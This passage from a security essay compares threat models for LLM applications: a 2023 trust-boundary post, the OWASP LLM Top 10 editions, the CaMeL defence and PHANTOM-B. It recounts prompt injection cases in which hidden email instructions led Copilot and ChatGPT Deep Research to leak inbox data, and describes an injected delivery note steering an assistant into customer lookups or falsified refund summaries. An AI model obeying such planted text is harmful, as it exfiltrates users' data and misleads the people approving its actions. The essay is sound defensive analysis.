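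Relying on the user to notice a bad link isn't enough either. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. An outsider's email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The user still had to click the link, but couldn't see that it contained their data.

Even a perfect check on answers would miss data that leaves by another route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the tool to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have detected it. OpenAI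 had fixed the flaw by early August 2025. In Klondike's diagram, the data leaves through a function behind TB02, where REC05 does call for checking the address.

### Enforcing the boundaries in code

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL that keeps track of where data came from. It has two LLMs and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time:

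1. The first LLM sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that sets out which functions to call and in what order.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to the second LLM, which can extract or summarise information but cannot call functions.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
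4. Before each function call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that the developer has written. It can then allow the call, block it or ask the user.

Suppose the shop's manager asks CaMeL to summarise the day's delivery notes and email the summary to the warehouse. The first LLM writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second LLM summarise them and sends the result. If a note contains an instruction to look up customers' addresses, it can't add that step to the program, because the first LLM never reads the note.

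The labels matter when untrusted text supplies a value that the program needs. If the manager had asked for the summary to go to an address given in one of the notes, an attacker could have substituted his own address. The program would be the same, but the address would be labeled as coming from a customer, and a rule in the interpreter could block the email. Klondike's drawing loses this information when an outsider's text sits in a trusted store.

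Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, with injections planted in the data. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while a system without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended system.

Some kinds of work are harder for this design than that average suggests. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is difficult to plan before reading the email, and the design prevents the system from following the email's instructions. Developers also have to write the rules, and if the interpreter asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything.

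CaMeL's guarantee covers which functions run and what data they receive, but not whether a summary is true. A customer's delivery note could still cause the second LLM to report falsely that every parcel had arrived. CaMeL would then send that summary to the warehouse, because the manager had asked it to send one.

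## Who cited the post and what later work kept

Klondike wrote his threat model to help settle a debate inside OWASP's new project, and the post most clearly influenced the list the project produced. OWASP (2023) published version 1.1 of the Top 10 for LLM Applications on 16 October, about four months after the post. Three of the list's ten entries link to the post: prompt injection, insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure.

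### Shared wording

Some of the wording is also similar. The last column of the table shows what became of each phrase in the next edition, which OWASP (2024) published in November 2024 but dated 2025.

| Klondike's post | OWASP's version 1.1 | Entry in version 1.1 | Same entry in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB01 is a "two-way trust boundary" | Users and the application form "a two-way trust boundary" | Sensitive information disclosure | Dropped |
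| "Output controlled by prompt input" | Output "can be controlled by prompt input" | Insecure output handling | Kept |
| Treat the LLM's access "as though it were a typical user" | "Treat the model as any other user" | Insecure output handling | Kept |
| Users can retrieve anything presented to an LLM | Anything sensitive in the fine-tuning data could reach a user | Sensitive information disclosure | Dropped |

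The advice to treat the model as a user changed meaning between Klondike's post and OWASP's version. Klondike applies it to TB03, where code has to decide whose records the LLM may read. OWASP applies it to the model's output, which the application should validate before passing it to a function. The shop needs both checks. If the model requests order 1234, the code should confirm that 1234 is a valid order number and that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. With only the first check, a customer could still read another customer's order.

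Version 1.1 also recommends that developers establish trust boundaries between the LLM, external sources and "extensible functionality" (plugins and other functions). These are Klondike's TB01 and TB02. The 2025 edition no longer lists this as a separate measure, but mentions trust boundaries under adversarial testing, where testers treat the model as an untrusted user and check whether the boundaries work. That's less useful to someone designing a new application, because testing can find a missing boundary only after the application is built.

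The 2025 edition still links to the post under prompt injection and improper output handling, and OWASP's web page on improper output handling also has the link. The edition dropped the link under sensitive information disclosure, along with the sentence about the two-way boundary.

One of Klondike's points became more prominent in the 2025 edition, however. In a new entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Its example is a bank's chatbot with a $5,000 daily transaction limit written into the prompt. OWASP says it added the entry because of real exploits and requests from the community, so the idea may not have come from Klondike.

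### What OWASP added

The most important addition is human approval. Klondike never mentions it, although the "appropriate restrictions" in REC05 could include it. Version 1.1 recommends it in several entries. For example, an application should ask the user before sending or deleting emails. The shop already does something similar when it sends refund requests over £30 to an employee for approval.

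OWASP also warns that a compromised LLM can hide or change information before the user sees it. Suppose the employee reviewing a £65 refund reads only the assistant's summary. An attacker who controls the assistant can write a convincing one. The approval screen should therefore take the order from the database and the amount from the actual refund request.

OWASP also added an entry on excessive agency, in which it advises developers to limit the functions an LLM can call. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's emails using a plugin that can also send them. A malicious email makes the assistant send spam from that person's mailbox. Under Klondike's REC05, the developer would check each request to send an email. OWASP first suggests a plugin that can only read emails, which is better because there are then no such requests to check. Klondike mentions least privilege, meaning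 that a component gets only the access its task needs, but he applies it to private data at TB03.

In the same entry, OWASP says that a function acting for a user should run with that user's permissions, whereas REC07 doesn't specify which user's permissions the LLM should have. Confusingly, in the prompt injection entry in version 1.1, OWASP tells developers to give the LLM "its own API tokens", which are credentials for calling other services. Like REC07, this advice could lead a developer to create one powerful account for the assistant. OWASP improved it in the 2025 edition by telling developers to give the tokens to the application and handle the functions in code.

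The excessive agency entry is probably the closest in the list to REC07, but it doesn't link to Klondike's post in either edition. So the links don't reliably show which ideas came from him.

### How much the citations show

Klondike helped write the OWASP list that cites him. OWASP names him as a contributor to version 1.1, and his biography for the RSA Conference, a large security-industry event, calls him the original author of the first two entries, prompt injection and insecure output handling. Two of the three links to his post are in those entries, and he may have added them himself. Some shared phrasing between the post and his contributions is also to be expected, since he wrote both in the same summer.

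The OWASP project normally linked to work connected to its contributors. The prompt injection entry, for example, also links to design advice from Kudelski Security, which had an employee among the contributors. But this means the OWASP links don't count as independent endorsements.

It's also hard to say who thought of what. The post came out before the list, but Klondike wrote it after about a week of discussion with the other participants, and some phrases that appear in both may have come from those talks.

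The way OWASP chose the entries provides some outside support. According to OWASP, nearly 500 experts took part, more than 125 of them as active contributors. They wrote up 43 possible threats, cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, and put each entry through public review. Many people with no stake in Klondike's post therefore agreed that prompt injection and insecure output handling were serious risks. But they voted on the risks, and someone could vote for both without thinking his three boundaries were the best way to find them.

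Outside OWASP, Chris Romeo interviewed Klondike about the threat model on The Threat Modeling Podcast, in a 51-minute episode titled *Gavin Klondike -- Threat modeling for large language model applications*, released on 2 August 2024. The episode notes link to the post. Romeo evidently still thought the exercise was worth discussing more than a year later. But an author explaining his own work is much weaker evidence than a company's account of what it found when it applied the three boundaries to a real product would be.

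### What was new in June 2023

Other people had already published most of the ideas behind the post. Klondike's text names none of them, but several appear in OWASP's references.

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper about attacks on real LLM applications. Klondike's decision to put web pages and emails in the same untrusted box as users follows from this kind of attack. On 25 May, six days before OWASP's kick-off call, Kudelski Security published *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*, a title that nearly summarizes REC01.

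The programmer Simon Willison had gone further in April with his dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the LLM that can call functions. CaMeL later built on this design. Klondike's diagram has a single LLM that both reads everything and requests function calls, and he doesn't recommend splitting it. This is a gap, because a split would have helped against attacks such as the instruction hidden in a delivery note.

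Klondike's contribution was to put the known problems into one diagram and analyse it with STRIDE, which he described as a standard framework. He didn't present the result as a discovery, but it was useful in a field with plenty of attack demonstrations and little organised guidance. A developer who had never read the research could use it to work out where each control belonged.

### PHANTOM-B

Later guides still start from a diagram. OWASP included one in version 1.1 of its LLM Top 10, showing how data flows through a hypothetical LLM application and where each of the ten risks arises. Shostack's PHANTOM-B, published in July 2026, also starts from a data-flow diagram, but it doesn't mention Klondike.

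Shostack uses STRIDE for the whole system and PHANTOM-B for the parts that involve an LLM. The name comes from the initials of eight threats. The table turns each one into a question for the shop and compares it with Klondike's list:

| Threat in PHANTOM-B | A question for the shop | Klondike's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What could a stranger's email make the assistant do? | VULN01 |
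| Hallucination | What happens if the assistant invents a lost parcel? | Excluded |
| Anthropomorphization | Do staff expect the assistant to feel bound by its instructions? | Not discussed |
| Non-explainability | Can the shop explain why one customer got a refund and another didn't? | Not discussed |
| Training issues | Could bad training data change the assistant's answers? | Excluded |
| Over-reliance | Which refunds does nobody else check? | Partly covered by VULN05 |
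| Missing security engineering | Do the functions check permissions? | VULN07, among others |
| Biases | Does the assistant treat some groups of customers worse? | Excluded |

PHANTOM-B therefore covers most of what Klondike left out. STRIDE users could easily miss the threat of non-explainability, for example, because it needs no attacker. Shostack points out that asking the LLM to explain itself doesn't help, since it will give a plausible reason whether or not it's the real one. If a customer complains about a refusal, the shop needs its own record of the rule its code applied.

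Shostack intends the eight threats to help people find problems, and warns that a problem may not fit neatly into one of them. This should save a team from arguing over whether prompt injection is spoofing or tampering.

Shostack left controls out of PHANTOM-B on purpose, because other people cover them and they change faster than the threats. A team that uses PHANTOM-B will still need something like Klondike's recommendations, and may also need his trust boundaries. Shostack calls missing security engineering a "catch all", and much of what Klondike found at TB02 and TB03 would fall under it. A refund function that isn't given the customer's identity would be one item among many there, but someone working through TB02 would come to it directly. Shostack would presumably expect a team using PHANTOM-B to find that flaw with STRIDE.

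### Whether agents need a different diagram

Shostack also thinks data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover MCP servers, which are programs that offer functions to LLMs through a standard protocol. His only support is an example in which a client's software calls a company's product, which runs a model with weights downloaded from Hugging Face. Ordinary boxes and arrows are enough to draw this, since an LLM takes in data and sends it out like any other part of a system.

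The example is easy to draw, however, because it shows no functions for the model to call. Agents, in which an LLM repeatedly chooses the next step, are harder to draw usefully. According to OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency, they typically call an LLM many times and use earlier results to direct later calls. An injection can come from a compromised function that ran several steps earlier, or from another agent.

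The shop manager's assistant can read delivery notes and look up customers. The diagram has an arrow for each, and the manager is allowed to do both. The attack works only if the assistant reads a malicious note before it looks up customers, but the arrows don't show the order. An agent with ten functions has 90 ways to call one and then a different one, and the diagram shows the same ten connections for all of them.

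This is a good argument for methods designed for agents, such as MAESTRO. Shostack includes MAESTRO in a table of alternatives and rates the effort of learning it as "very high" because it doesn't follow the four-question framework that he regards as the industry standard. He did not evaluate how detailed it is or whether its threats are distinctive, so his table doesn't show whether MAESTRO would find attacks that a simpler method misses.

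OWASP (2026) links the risks in its latest LLM list to a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, so it evidently thinks agents should have their own list of threats. But a team can apply a new list to an old kind of diagram, so the separate list doesn't settle the argument about diagrams.

Shostack seems right that the existing notation can represent an agent. But the drawing alone won't reveal an attack that depends on the order of events, so the team has to write rules beside it. For the manager's assistant, one rule at TB02 would stop the attack. After the assistant reads a delivery note, the application blocks customer lookups until that task is over and the note is no longer in the prompt.
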